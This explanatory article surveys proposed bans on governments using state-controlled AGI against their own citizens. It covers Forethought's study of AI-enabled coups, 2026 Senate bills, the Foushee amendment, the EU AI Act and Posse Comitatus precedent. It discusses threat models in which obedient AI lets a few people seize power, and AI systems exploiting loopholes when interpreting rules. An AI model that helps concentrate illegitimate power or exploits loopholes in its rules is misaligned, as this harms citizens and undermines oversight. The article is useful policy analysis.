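# Prohibitions on domestic political and surveillance use of state-controlled AGI

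## What a domestic-use ban is and why people propose one

A domestic-use ban is a rule that forbids a government to use its most capable AI systems against its own population, whether to watch people, win elections or suppress dissent. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. American law already contains similar restrictions. Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act has made it a crime to use the armed forces to execute domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has put wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States under the supervision of a special court. A domestic-use ban would restrict AI that could do much of the work of the soldiers and eavesdroppers these laws restrain.

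### Three ways to control a system

A government can control an AGI that it did not build. It can own the system or the company behind it, direct the company by law without owning it, or use the system through a contract or privileged access, meaning access that the public gets later or not at all. In late 2026, private companies still own the leading American models, so a ban limited to government-owned AI would cover almost nothing.

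Government ownership is nonetheless under open discussion. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued at about $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described those talks as very preliminary, and Smillie (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the reports contained "a lot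 of inaccuracies". A 5 percent stake would not let the government run OpenAI, but as Axios pointed out, it would give the government a financial interest in whether a model goes on sale, at a time when officials are also weighing whether to limit releases.

Adam Thierer rejects all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization and outright state ownership "hard" nationalization, and argues that both replace competition with political choice and endanger free speech. The journalist Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), instead wants the government to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. The case for a domestic-use ban holds under either plan, because Ackerman's would give the models to the government that the ban restrains,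 and Thierer's would leave them in private hands, where the government could still reach them through law and contract.

The Defense Production Act is the broadest of the legal tools. This Korean War statute lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the powers it grants. The government can require a company to fill government orders first for a product already on sale, which it does routinely. It can also compel a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary, though presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the 1950s. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models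 for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have an arguable case if it demanded the same model without the contractual limits. An order to retrain Claude and remove its guardrails would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the statute does not clearly let the president demand one. No court ruled on the question, and Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban it across the government.

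The government acted faster under export law. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling them for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the restriction about three weeks later, according to DW.

Privileged access has grown more quietly. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any mandatory licence. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger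 rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). When the restriction ended in July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". But Tom's Hardware cites reports that the commerce secretary had warned Altman against releasing the model without approval. Both accounts may be accurate. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying of the Defense Production Act that the mere availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage". A company that has seen a rival's models become unavailable for three weeks has reason to treat a government request as more than voluntary.

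The latest step was a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These promises cover how companies run themselves, not what agencies may do with the models. Rozenshtein had complained in February that Congress had set no substantive rules even for military AI.

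### The three forbidden uses

For surveillance, an agency might feed phone locations and street-camera footage to an AI system and get a daily account of where each resident of a city went and whom they met. To gain an electoral advantage, officials might use the system, at public expense, to write a separate message to every undecided voter in the closest districts on behalf of the president's party. To suppress dissent, they might have it search the tax and licensing records of only the government's critics until it finds something to prosecute, which could look like ordinary law enforcement.

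One act can fall under all three. Suppose an agency asks the system for a list of a protest's organisers. Compiling it from private messages and phone locations is surveillance. If the protest is against the governing party's candidate and the list reaches the campaign, the campaign can use it against its opponents in the election. It is suppression if police use the list to detain the organisers the night before the protest.

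But a city might also compile the names from permit applications to know which streets to close. This makes a ban hard to draft, because a rule against making such lists would stop the city too. Limiting the rule to lists made for a bad purpose would avoid this, but someone would then have to prove what the officials intended, and officials rarely write that down. Existing American law adds to the difficulty because it covers spying, electioneering and the use of force in separate statutes with separate enforcers, each of whom may assume the list is another's responsibility.

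### The argument from labour

Governments could misuse computers long before AI. The argument that AI calls for new rules is mostly about labour, and it runs like this:

1. Repression has always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Sufficiently capable AI can do those people's work.
3. If one central project controls the best AI, a handful of people control that labour.
4. Rules on how the government may use AI therefore have to do some of the restraining that the need for cooperation used to do.

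The fullest version of this argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, who can refuse orders or carry them out slowly. A large bureaucracy is also hard to direct, even when everyone in it is willing. AI systems, however, could be built to obey one person. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each working around the clock, or roughly five times a person's hours. The number of copies assumes that the systems need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a forecast.

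Forethought's main worry is a coup, which would require robots and autonomous weapons to replace soldiers. The three forbidden uses require much less, because reading messages, writing to voters and assembling prosecutions are desk work. Forethought accepts that AI in civilian government could make surveillance, propaganda and the targeting of opponents far easier without any military deployment. A domestic-use ban may therefore be needed sooner than protection against a robot army. Governments already use AI for much more than office work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that Claude played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets during the fighting with Iran.

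The third step is the most open to doubt. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise and as AI speeds up AI research, and notes that a congressional commission has called for a single national effort, a Manhattan Project for AI. That has not happened. Several American companies compete at the front, and Forethought itself says that rival groups can keep one another in check if everyone has strong AI. But competition between companies does little to check a government that is a customer of all of them. Rozenshtein wrote that by February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Early government access to every company's newest model would bring some of the same concentration without any merger.

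A sceptic can also object that a leader who is prepared to end democracy is unlikely to obey a statute. Forethought concedes that such a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but answers that no one person can remove all of them, and that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opening. This answer is more convincing for small abuses than for a coup, because an official who is tempted to look up a political opponent has a career to lose and colleagues who know the rule. Safeguards can also slow a government's adoption of AI while its foreign rivals press on, so Forethought prefers rules that give up little capability.

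Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Alignment alone would not prevent domestic misuse, because those people may intend repression. If a minister orders a list of dissidents and the system compiles it, the system has worked as designed. Forethought argues that alignment "is not sufficient", because a perfectly aligned system that serves a coup leader is still a catastrophe.

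Training the system to obey the law, and to refuse illegal orders even from its legitimate operator, goes somewhat further but leaves two gaps. The first is that developers may not settle whether the law or the head of state comes first, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where a military system is trained to follow both. The second is that a system that refuses only illegal orders will carry out any repression the law permits. Forethought's remedies include rules for both AI systems and the governments that use them.

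### How long a rule lasts, and what to ask of it

The most relevant parts of the US Constitution are the First Amendment, which protects speech, the press, peaceful assembly and petition, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only on probable cause. Both restrict the government but generally not private companies. Changing their text requires two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, though courts can reinterpret them more easily. A statute is easier to change because it requires only a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A president can revoke an executive order alone. An agency's internal policy is weaker still, since the agency's head can usually rewrite it.

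Recent AI policy includes rules that are easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to report on how they trained and tested their models. The presidency has since changed hands, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks the order "defunct" (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). According to Forethought, the only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. Statutes can also expire. Congress renews the Defense Production Act for limited terms, and the term in force in February 2026 ran only to September.

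A rule's strength depends not only on its durability but also on whom it binds, what it forbids, what it exempts, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for breaking it. A hypothetical ban might read, in full, "No federal agency shall use AI to monitor the political activity of Americans." It binds only federal agencies, so a city police force could do the monitoring and share the results with them. It forbids monitoring, which may not cover searching data an agency already holds. It contains no exemptions, but a real bill would probably gain one for national security, and the ban's reach would then depend heavily on who decides what counts as national security.

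The sentence doesn't specify who would check compliance, and an outside inspector without a security clearance could not see classified work anyway. It also sets no penalty for breaking the rule, whereas the Posse Comitatus Act makes a violation a crime. The executive order of June 2026 ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If a president issued the imaginary ban as an order with the same clause, a person whom an agency had monitored could not sue under it.

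## What the proposed bans say

Actual proposals are longer than the one-sentence ban above, and the same request can be lawful under one and forbidden under another. For example, an agency might ask an AI system to rank a city's residents by how likely each is to organise a protest, using public posts, old permit applications and purchased phone location data, without suspecting anyone of a crime. Most people who want a domestic-use ban would want it to prevent this, but whether a given text does so depends on a few words, and often on which agency is asking.

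### Forethought's rules for government AI

Forethought's study of coups has the broadest wording, in a table of candidate rules. Under these rules, government AI "should not serve partisan interests". Officials could use advanced systems only for legitimate state functions, overseen by several independent parties, and never to consolidate their own power. AI systems should also follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. An appendix adds that developers should, if possible, train a system to obey only orders that fit the official purpose of its institution, so a tax agency's system would refuse a request for campaign strategy. More speculatively, the appendix raises the possibility of an absolute ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection.

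Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it. If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the models the project trains. It recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations oversee the project. It also recommends formal rules against using the project for a person's or party's political gain, and says no single official should have too much power to direct it.

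Forethought thinks AI might become good enough at campaigning to win landslides for whoever controls it, so it also recommends that the project make such skills public where possible. Otherwise, the project should give people outside the leadership, including auditors and legislators from more than one party, the same access as the head of state. If even that is too risky, they should at least see the records of how others use the system.

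These rules differ in how well they guard against the protest ranking. The partisan-interest rule depends on why officials want the list, and they could say they need it to plan police shifts. The rule about following the law helps only if another law already forbids the ranking. Shared oversight probably helps most, because an opposition legislator who reads the logs would see the request and could make a scandal of it, though perhaps only after the system had answered.

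Forethought has "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work. Laws are often unclear when the parties to a dispute make contradictory claims about them. Misuse can look like ordinary lobbying and may become visible only over many sessions. Strict rules also have drawbacks, which a power-hungry leader can cite as a respectable reason to remove them.

Someone then has to settle the unclear cases. If developers train a system to follow what a rule's drafters intended, the drafters gain power that nobody else can see in the text. A system that defers completely to an official committee would let that committee stage a coup. A system that interprets the text itself may act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought most confidently recommends putting a very large effort into finding odd cases in advance and testing both the rules and the systems against them. That is sensible advice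 for a developer, but a legislature has to vote on words, and the bills before Congress in 2026 are much more definite.

### The Senate bills

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. The bill limits AI in nuclear launches and autonomous weapons. It also bars the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". This ban applies regardless of where the data came from. The bill adds that the department may "in no event" use AI "solely" to monitor, track, profile or target activity that the First Amendment protects, or the lawful exercise of other rights.

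The bill does not define its test. The wording resembles the standard American police must meet to stop someone briefly in the street, which requires an officer to point to specific facts about that person. But Slotkin's test requires a legal basis and doesn't mention facts, so a department lawyer might argue that a general statute is enough. The best counterargument is that the word "individualized" seems to require a separate justification for each person, though it is unclear what it requires for a group. The department would also decide for itself whether it had a legal basis, since the bill doesn't require a judge or other outside official to approve it and sets no penalty for acting without one.

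If the Army asked for the protest ranking, the word "individualized" would probably block the request. The Army would need a reason to profile each resident, and the ranking is meant to find people it has no reason to look at yet. Buying the phone locations from a data broker would not avoid the ban, which covers data of any origin.

The sentence about First Amendment activity sounds tougher than the test of a legal basis for each person, but it is easier to evade. It covers only AI used "solely" to watch protected activity, and an official can nearly always find a second purpose. The Army, for example, could say it wanted the ranking partly to protect a nearby base. If Congress cut the legal-basis test in negotiation and kept the First Amendment sentence, the bill would lose most of its force without looking much different.

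Slotkin's bill is firmer on surveillance than on weapons. The defense secretary can waive its limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but cannot waive its limits on surveillance. To issue a weapons waiver, the secretary must certify to the congressional defense committees that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system errs no more often than trained people do.

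The bill's largest gap is that it binds only the Defense Department. That department includes the National Security Agency, the country's main electronic eavesdropping agency, so the bill would cover a great deal of surveillance capacity. It would not cover the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or any city police force. Homeland Security could still order the protest ranking from a commercial AI system after the bill became law. The *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Slotkin's office, describes the clause as reinforcing existing protections against "domestic mass surveillance". The bill itself doesn't contain the word "mass", and its ban would apply whether the target was one person or a whole city.

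Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, also a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in June. It too binds only the Defense Department, but it lists the forbidden products one by one. The department could not use AI on information about a US person in the United States in order to:

- match the person's identity across datasets;
- track the person or map their routines;
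- analyse their associations, contacts or movements;
- give them a risk score, threat score or other predictive assessment;
- keep a watchlist, dossier or similar record on them;
- select them for investigation or police attention, unless federal law expressly authorises it and the department has a lawful, documented reason.

This text forbids the protest ranking most plainly, because a ranking by likelihood is a predictive assessment. Nobody has to show what the officials intended to do with the ranking. The list also covers each step, from collecting the data to passing on the results, so the department could not avoid the ban by leaving the final score to someone else.

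Slotkin's bill protects anyone in the country, while Gillibrand's protects only a "United States person", a term from surveillance law that chiefly means citizens and lawful permanent residents. A foreign student who organises a campus protest is usually neither, so under Gillibrand's wording the Army could rank a city's foreign students as long as it left everyone else out.

*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes the bill's exceptions as narrow. The department may use AI to defend its networks, or with the informed consent of the person concerned. It may also use AI for counterintelligence and to protect its own people and bases, if the aim is to identify, assess or warn of a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". A general worry about unrest would not meet that description, but a public call to blockade a particular base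 might. The Army could then argue for looking into everyone who shared the call, though that would still be far fewer people than the whole city.

A separate clause forbids the department to use public, purchased or leaked data for the "primary purpose" of getting around existing legal protections. The clause is weak because that purpose is hard to prove and because it doesn't apply where there are no such protections. The main list, however, doesn't distinguish bought data from any other kind. The bill also treats domestic person-by-person analysis as a "high-consequence" use. An official of at least under-secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a use in writing before the department deploys it. The armed services committees normally get 15 days' notice, though in extraordinary circumstances the secretary can tell them up to 48 hours afterwards.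 Presumably this procedure is for uses that the exceptions allow, since the bill bans the rest.

Senator Adam Schiff of California followed within a week with the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to profile people "based solely on constitutionally protected activities", or to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. The limits would also cover the logistical, intelligence and operational support that the department gives other agencies, which the other two bills only partly address. They would apply, for example, if the military supplied Homeland Security with data for the protest ranking.

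The word "solely" still weakens a ban, and AI makes the problem worse. A detective who opens a file on someone because of a speech has one reason, and an investigator can find it. A ranking system may weigh hundreds of facts about each resident, including age, address, purchases, past arrests and attendance at rallies. Its output almost never rests solely on protected activity, even when that activity determines who ranks highest.

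All this wording applies to AI in general. The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills both use a definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which is broad enough to include ordinary prediction software, so officials could not avoid the bans by arguing that a system falls short of AGI.

### The Foushee amendment and the 2027 defense bill

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, tried a different method in June by seeking to restrict funding. Her amendment to the yearly defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would bar the Defense Department from spending any money on an AI system used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it. It would also bar spending on AI used for surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, or the department's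 own privacy directive.

The definition of domestic surveillance is broad and includes "predictive analytics of individuals or groups", but the ban covers only surveillance that existing law already restricts. Police do not need a warrant to read public posts or permit applications, so an Army ranking built from those would pass the warrant test. The government has also bought phone location data on the theory that a purchase requires no warrant. The ban therefore offers little protection against what AI can infer from data that the law leaves open.

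The reference to the Privacy Act may matter more. That act generally forbids agencies to keep records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, such as a file of who attended which rally. But it allows records that a statute authorises and those within the scope of authorised law enforcement, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. An agency might also argue that a forecast of who will organise a protest doesn't describe how anyone has exercised a right.

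The amendment refers to the privacy directive "as in effect on the date of the enactment", so the secretary could not loosen the ban later by rewriting the directive. Another clause preserves the secretary's authority to conduct lawful foreign intelligence activities. An agency that believed a foreign government was paying for the protests would cite this clause.

Foushee and Slotkin both sought to add their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. It is one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass, so it is a good place for proposals that would fail alone. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Many of them speed up adoption, while others make the defense department write standards. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*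 describes a section that falls short of a ban but requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" their AI for lawfulness and fairness, among other things.

The 2027 bill might go further. Its early text from a House Armed Services subcommittee included sections on the rapid deployment of AI models and on policy for autonomous systems. In early June Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her proposal to be in the Senate committee's starting text, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). She was speaking a week before the committee met, so her remark doesn't show what the committee adopted. Foushee's amendment doesn't show what the House wants either. She submitted it to the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on, and many submitted amendments never get a vote.

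The bill then met opposition unrelated to AI. The Senate committee had sent its version to the full chamber on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). On 14 July a motion to open debate on it failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats were protesting against the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House had arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill before sending it to the Senate.

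In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing a bill passed by the full House with one that had cleared only a Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was urging Congress to add limits. So in late October 2026 there was no final act, and neither chamber's text had a confirmed surveillance clause. Adding limits to a must-pass bill is a less reliable way to enact them in a year when the bill itself almost fails.

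### Earlier bans in Washington and Brussels

The executive branch had already written its own ban into the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024 together with a presidential memorandum. The framework forbade agencies to use AI in national security systems to profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to infer someone's political identity from biometric data alone.

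The framework covered more of the government than the 2026 bills because it applied to national security systems in every agency that runs them, including parts of the FBI and Homeland Security. But it might not have prevented the protest ranking. The agency could add arrest records to the data and say that it was no longer relying solely on protected activity, or run the request on an ordinary office system, which the framework did not cover.

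The framework's current status is uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under it. Some of the framework's restrictions seem to survive as Defense Department policy, though not as statute. MeriTalk describes the ban on profiling people solely for protected activity as one of several restrictions "already reflected in DOD policy".

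The European Union's AI Act has banned several practices by public authorities and companies since February 2025. Authorities may not use profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. They also may not build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, or use biometric data to deduce a person's political opinions. The act bans scoring people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes.

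The ban on scoring is the one most likely to catch the protest ranking. If a European city ranked its residents and police then harassed those at the top, the city would have a hard time defending the list. A ranking that sat in a drawer might escape, because the ban depends on how the authorities treat people afterwards. The ban on predicting crime would not apply, since organising a protest is normally no crime. (An agency that set out to predict riots would be on riskier ground.)

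The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever does the work, including a private contractor. The exemption exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a domestic intelligence service ran the protest ranking for national security alone, the act would not apply, although national law and human rights law still would. If the police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the act would apply again because the system would no longer serve national security exclusively. However, the intelligence service is usually the first to decide what counts as national security, and it does so in secret.

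Elections get the weakest protection in all these texts. Only Forethought proposes a general rule against partisan use. The surveillance clauses in the American bills would stop some of the spying that a campaign might want, but would still let officials use an AI system to write messages to voters. The EU act classifies systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which subjects them to duties but does not ban them. It separately prohibits some harmful manipulation.

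### Fraud, terrorism and disease

The obvious objection to a broad ban is that governments have good reasons to search through populations. A fraud team looks for odd patterns across millions of claims before it suspects anyone. Counter-terrorism analysts look for an attacker whose name they don't know, and doctors tracing an outbreak need to know who met whom. Taken literally, a rule that requires a reason to look at each person forbids all of this, because the government finds the reason by searching. Defense Secretary Hegseth made a broader version of this complaint in January, when he said the department wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS.

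The proposals leave room for legitimate uses in different ways. Slotkin's bill opens by saying that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI, and its ban does not apply wherever the department has a legal basis for looking at a particular person. She told NOTUS that her limits were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". Gillibrand uses named exceptions, and Foushee protects network defence and foreign intelligence. For AI research that could serve good or bad ends, Forethought suggests that the system could either do the work by default while reviewers check the logs against each user's official duties, or wait until several people had signed off. Either method would be easy to apply to fraud work.

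These answers are only partly convincing. Under Gillibrand's bill, an Army auditor who used AI to score soldiers' expense claims for fraud would be giving US persons risk scores, and none of the exceptions obviously fits unless the soldiers had consented. Military doctors who traced an outbreak through a base would be analysing contacts and movements. They could perhaps call the disease a specific threat to personnel, but that exception covers only force protection and counterintelligence, and its drafters surely had attackers in mind. Congress could fix both cases with a sentence each. Counter-terrorism is harder, because an exception wide enough to allow a search for unknown attackers would also allow a search for unknown protest leaders, if an official is willing to call them a threat.

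The bills avoid most of this difficulty by binding only the Defense Department. The tax authorities, the FBI and the public health agencies can keep searching as before, so few people outside the military have reason to object. But those are also agencies that a government would use against its critics. A ban that covered them would need separate rules for tax fraud and epidemics, and some way to distinguish a terrorist cell from a protest committee before anyone knows which it is.

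## Keeping the military out of domestic law enforcement

The Posse Comitatus Act, which long predates any proposed bill on military software, restricts domestic use of the armed forces. Its single sentence sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who willfully uses the military "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" without express authority. (A posse comitatus was the group of citizens a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law.) The text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021) names those five services but not the Coast Guard, which the Act still does not cover. Until December 2021, the Act named only the Army and the Air Force, and Defense Department rules covered the other three.

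The Act dates from the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops enforced federal law in the South. During the 1876 presidential election, soldiers stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that newly freed Black men could vote. Rutherford Hayes won narrowly after disputed counts in those states, and Southern Democrats began trying to get the troops removed. Representative William Kimmel of Maryland, who introduced the bill, warned that a president might provoke resistance and then "in the name of order substitute his will for law".

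Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California retold this history in his *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025). He conceded that high principle was probably not the main motive, because the debate was largely about whether Black Americans would be able to vote in the South. This law, which now protects protesters, originally took protection away from voters. A domestic-use ban could have a similar side effect. If it kept federal AI out of all election matters, the Justice Department could not use AI to find counties that were illegally removing people from the voter rolls.

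### What counts as executing the laws

The Act doesn't define its key phrase, and the tests that courts now use come mostly from prosecutions that followed the siege of Wounded Knee, a village on a reservation in South Dakota. Supporters of the American Indian Movement occupied the village in February 1973 and held it for 71 days while FBI agents and US marshals surrounded them. The Army lent armoured personnel carriers and sent officers to advise, and military aircraft photographed the area. Prosecutors later charged people with obstructing law enforcement officers who were lawfully doing their duty. The defendants argued that law enforcement officers who relied on illegal military help were not acting lawfully.

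The judges answered with three different tests:

- In *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974), the judge asked whether military personnel had pervaded the work of the marshals and the FBI. He had a reasonable doubt, and acquitted.
- In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), the judge asked whether civilian officers had made direct, active use of soldiers. Investigating a crime would count as active use, but giving advice, delivering equipment and flying reconnaissance would not.
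- In *United States v. McArthur* (1975), the judge asked whether the military had exercised power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", meaning roughly that soldiers had given civilians orders or forced them to do something. He found that it had not, and an appeals court agreed.

Courts still use all three. Breyer treats them as versions of one question, which is whether the military executed the law or actively helped execute it, or played too indirect a part to matter. In the later cases he collects, the Act allowed indirect help such as the Navy holding and transporting a prisoner for the FBI, one Army officer taking part in a drug investigation, and the Air Force telling civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft.

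The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). A Navy criminal investigator had used software to look for child pornography on file-sharing computers throughout Washington State, whether or not their owners had any connection with the military. The results led to a civilian search warrant. The court agreed with the defendant that the investigator's work had pervaded the civilian police's, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence.

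### The exceptions

The Insurrection Act is the widest exception. It lets the president send in troops when a state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection. He can also send them without a request if he decides that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He can do the same when violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that their state fails to protect. President Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to enforce the desegregation of schools in Little Rock, Arkansas.

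Breyer thinks these conditions impose meaningful limits. The limits were once firmer, because a 1792 forerunner let the president call out the militia only after a judge found that the courts could not enforce the law. Congress later dropped that requirement. How far courts should defer to the president's own finding is still disputed, and Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that no court can settle the question without working through how the statute developed. If a domestic-use ban copied this exception, the president could suspend the ban during large protests, when he would have the most reason to do so.

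According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, the Act also exempts the National Guard unless it is in federal service. Otherwise, Guard troops answer to their governor, even on many federally funded missions, and can do police work if state law allows it. A governor could therefore have a Guard unit use an AI system to find protest leaders, including as a favour to the president.

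The District of Columbia has no governor, so the president commands its Guard. The Justice Department has long maintained that this Guard can also operate as a militia not covered by the Act, which gives the president a power in the capital that he could use elsewhere only with a governor's cooperation. President Trump sent Guard troops to patrol Washington in August 2025. A lawsuit over the deployment was still under way more than a year later, and Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reported on the appeal hearing of 14 October.

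Congress has also written many small exceptions. For example, troops may remove trespassers from national parks and help enforce quarantines. These exceptions are tolerable because each permits only a specific task.

### Passing information to the police

The most important exception for AI dates from 1981, when Congress let the military lend equipment to police, train them, and give them information it collects in the normal course of its own training or operations. Congress also told the military to consider police needs for information, as far as practicable, when planning those operations. Soldiers still may not take a direct part in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity.

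In 1981, shared information might have been a radar track of a smuggler's plane. Police still had to find the plane, identify the pilot, build a case and persuade a judge, which limited how much the military could contribute. An AGI could do nearly all of this work, including naming the suspect, assembling the evidence and drafting the warrant application. A police officer would only have to sign the application and carry out the warrant. The government could then argue that the military had only supplied information and that civilians had executed the law.

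*Dreyer* is the best precedent against that argument, because a military employee in that case also used software to search a civilian population and gave the police the result. *Red Feather* also helps because it counts investigating crime as active use. But an analyst could say the system was looking for threats to a military base and came across the suspects in the normal course of operations. That would make the case look more like the one of the Air Force and the unidentified aircraft.

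Careful wording can also help requests get around limits on military law enforcement. In June 2025, when troops were in Los Angeles, someone at U.S. Army North emailed federal agencies about how to phrase their requests for military help. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the email told them to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". If they couldn't describe an activity as protection, the Army couldn't do it. An AI system that screened requests for forbidden terms would have approved the rewritten ones.

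### The Army's files on civilians

The largest known programme of military spying on Americans involved very little that resembled executing the law. In the 1960s the Army expected to be sent to deal with riots in American cities, as it was in Detroit in 1967 and in several cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King in 1968. Its intelligence branch wanted to know in advance where trouble would start and who would lead it. Its agents first collected information on civil rights groups, then on opponents of the Vietnam War, and eventually on almost anyone who organised in public.

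Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed the Army's domestic surveillance programme in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. He wrote that nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators worked from some 300 offices nationwide. They sent reports to headquarters by teletype, and the Army was building a computer data bank at Fort Holabird in Baltimore. A Senate committee later estimated that the Army had kept files on about 100,000 people between the mid-1960s and 1971. Agents once attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren because they thought a local dissident might be there.

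Publicity ended the programme. After Pyle's article, the Army said it would close the Holabird data bank. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina held hearings early in 1971, and that March the Defense Department issued a directive that generally forbade collecting information on people unconnected with the department. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by some of the people under surveillance because they could not show a specific injury. Ervin tried to make such surveillance a crime, but Congress never passed his bill, so the department could still change the rule that replaced the programme.

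The Posse Comitatus Act was in force throughout, but it did little to limit the programme because agents who sat in meetings and filed reports were not compelling anyone and often were not investigating a crime. The practical limit was the cost of paying people to attend meetings and type up what they heard. An AGI that reads public posts and phone location data could easily compile 100,000 files.

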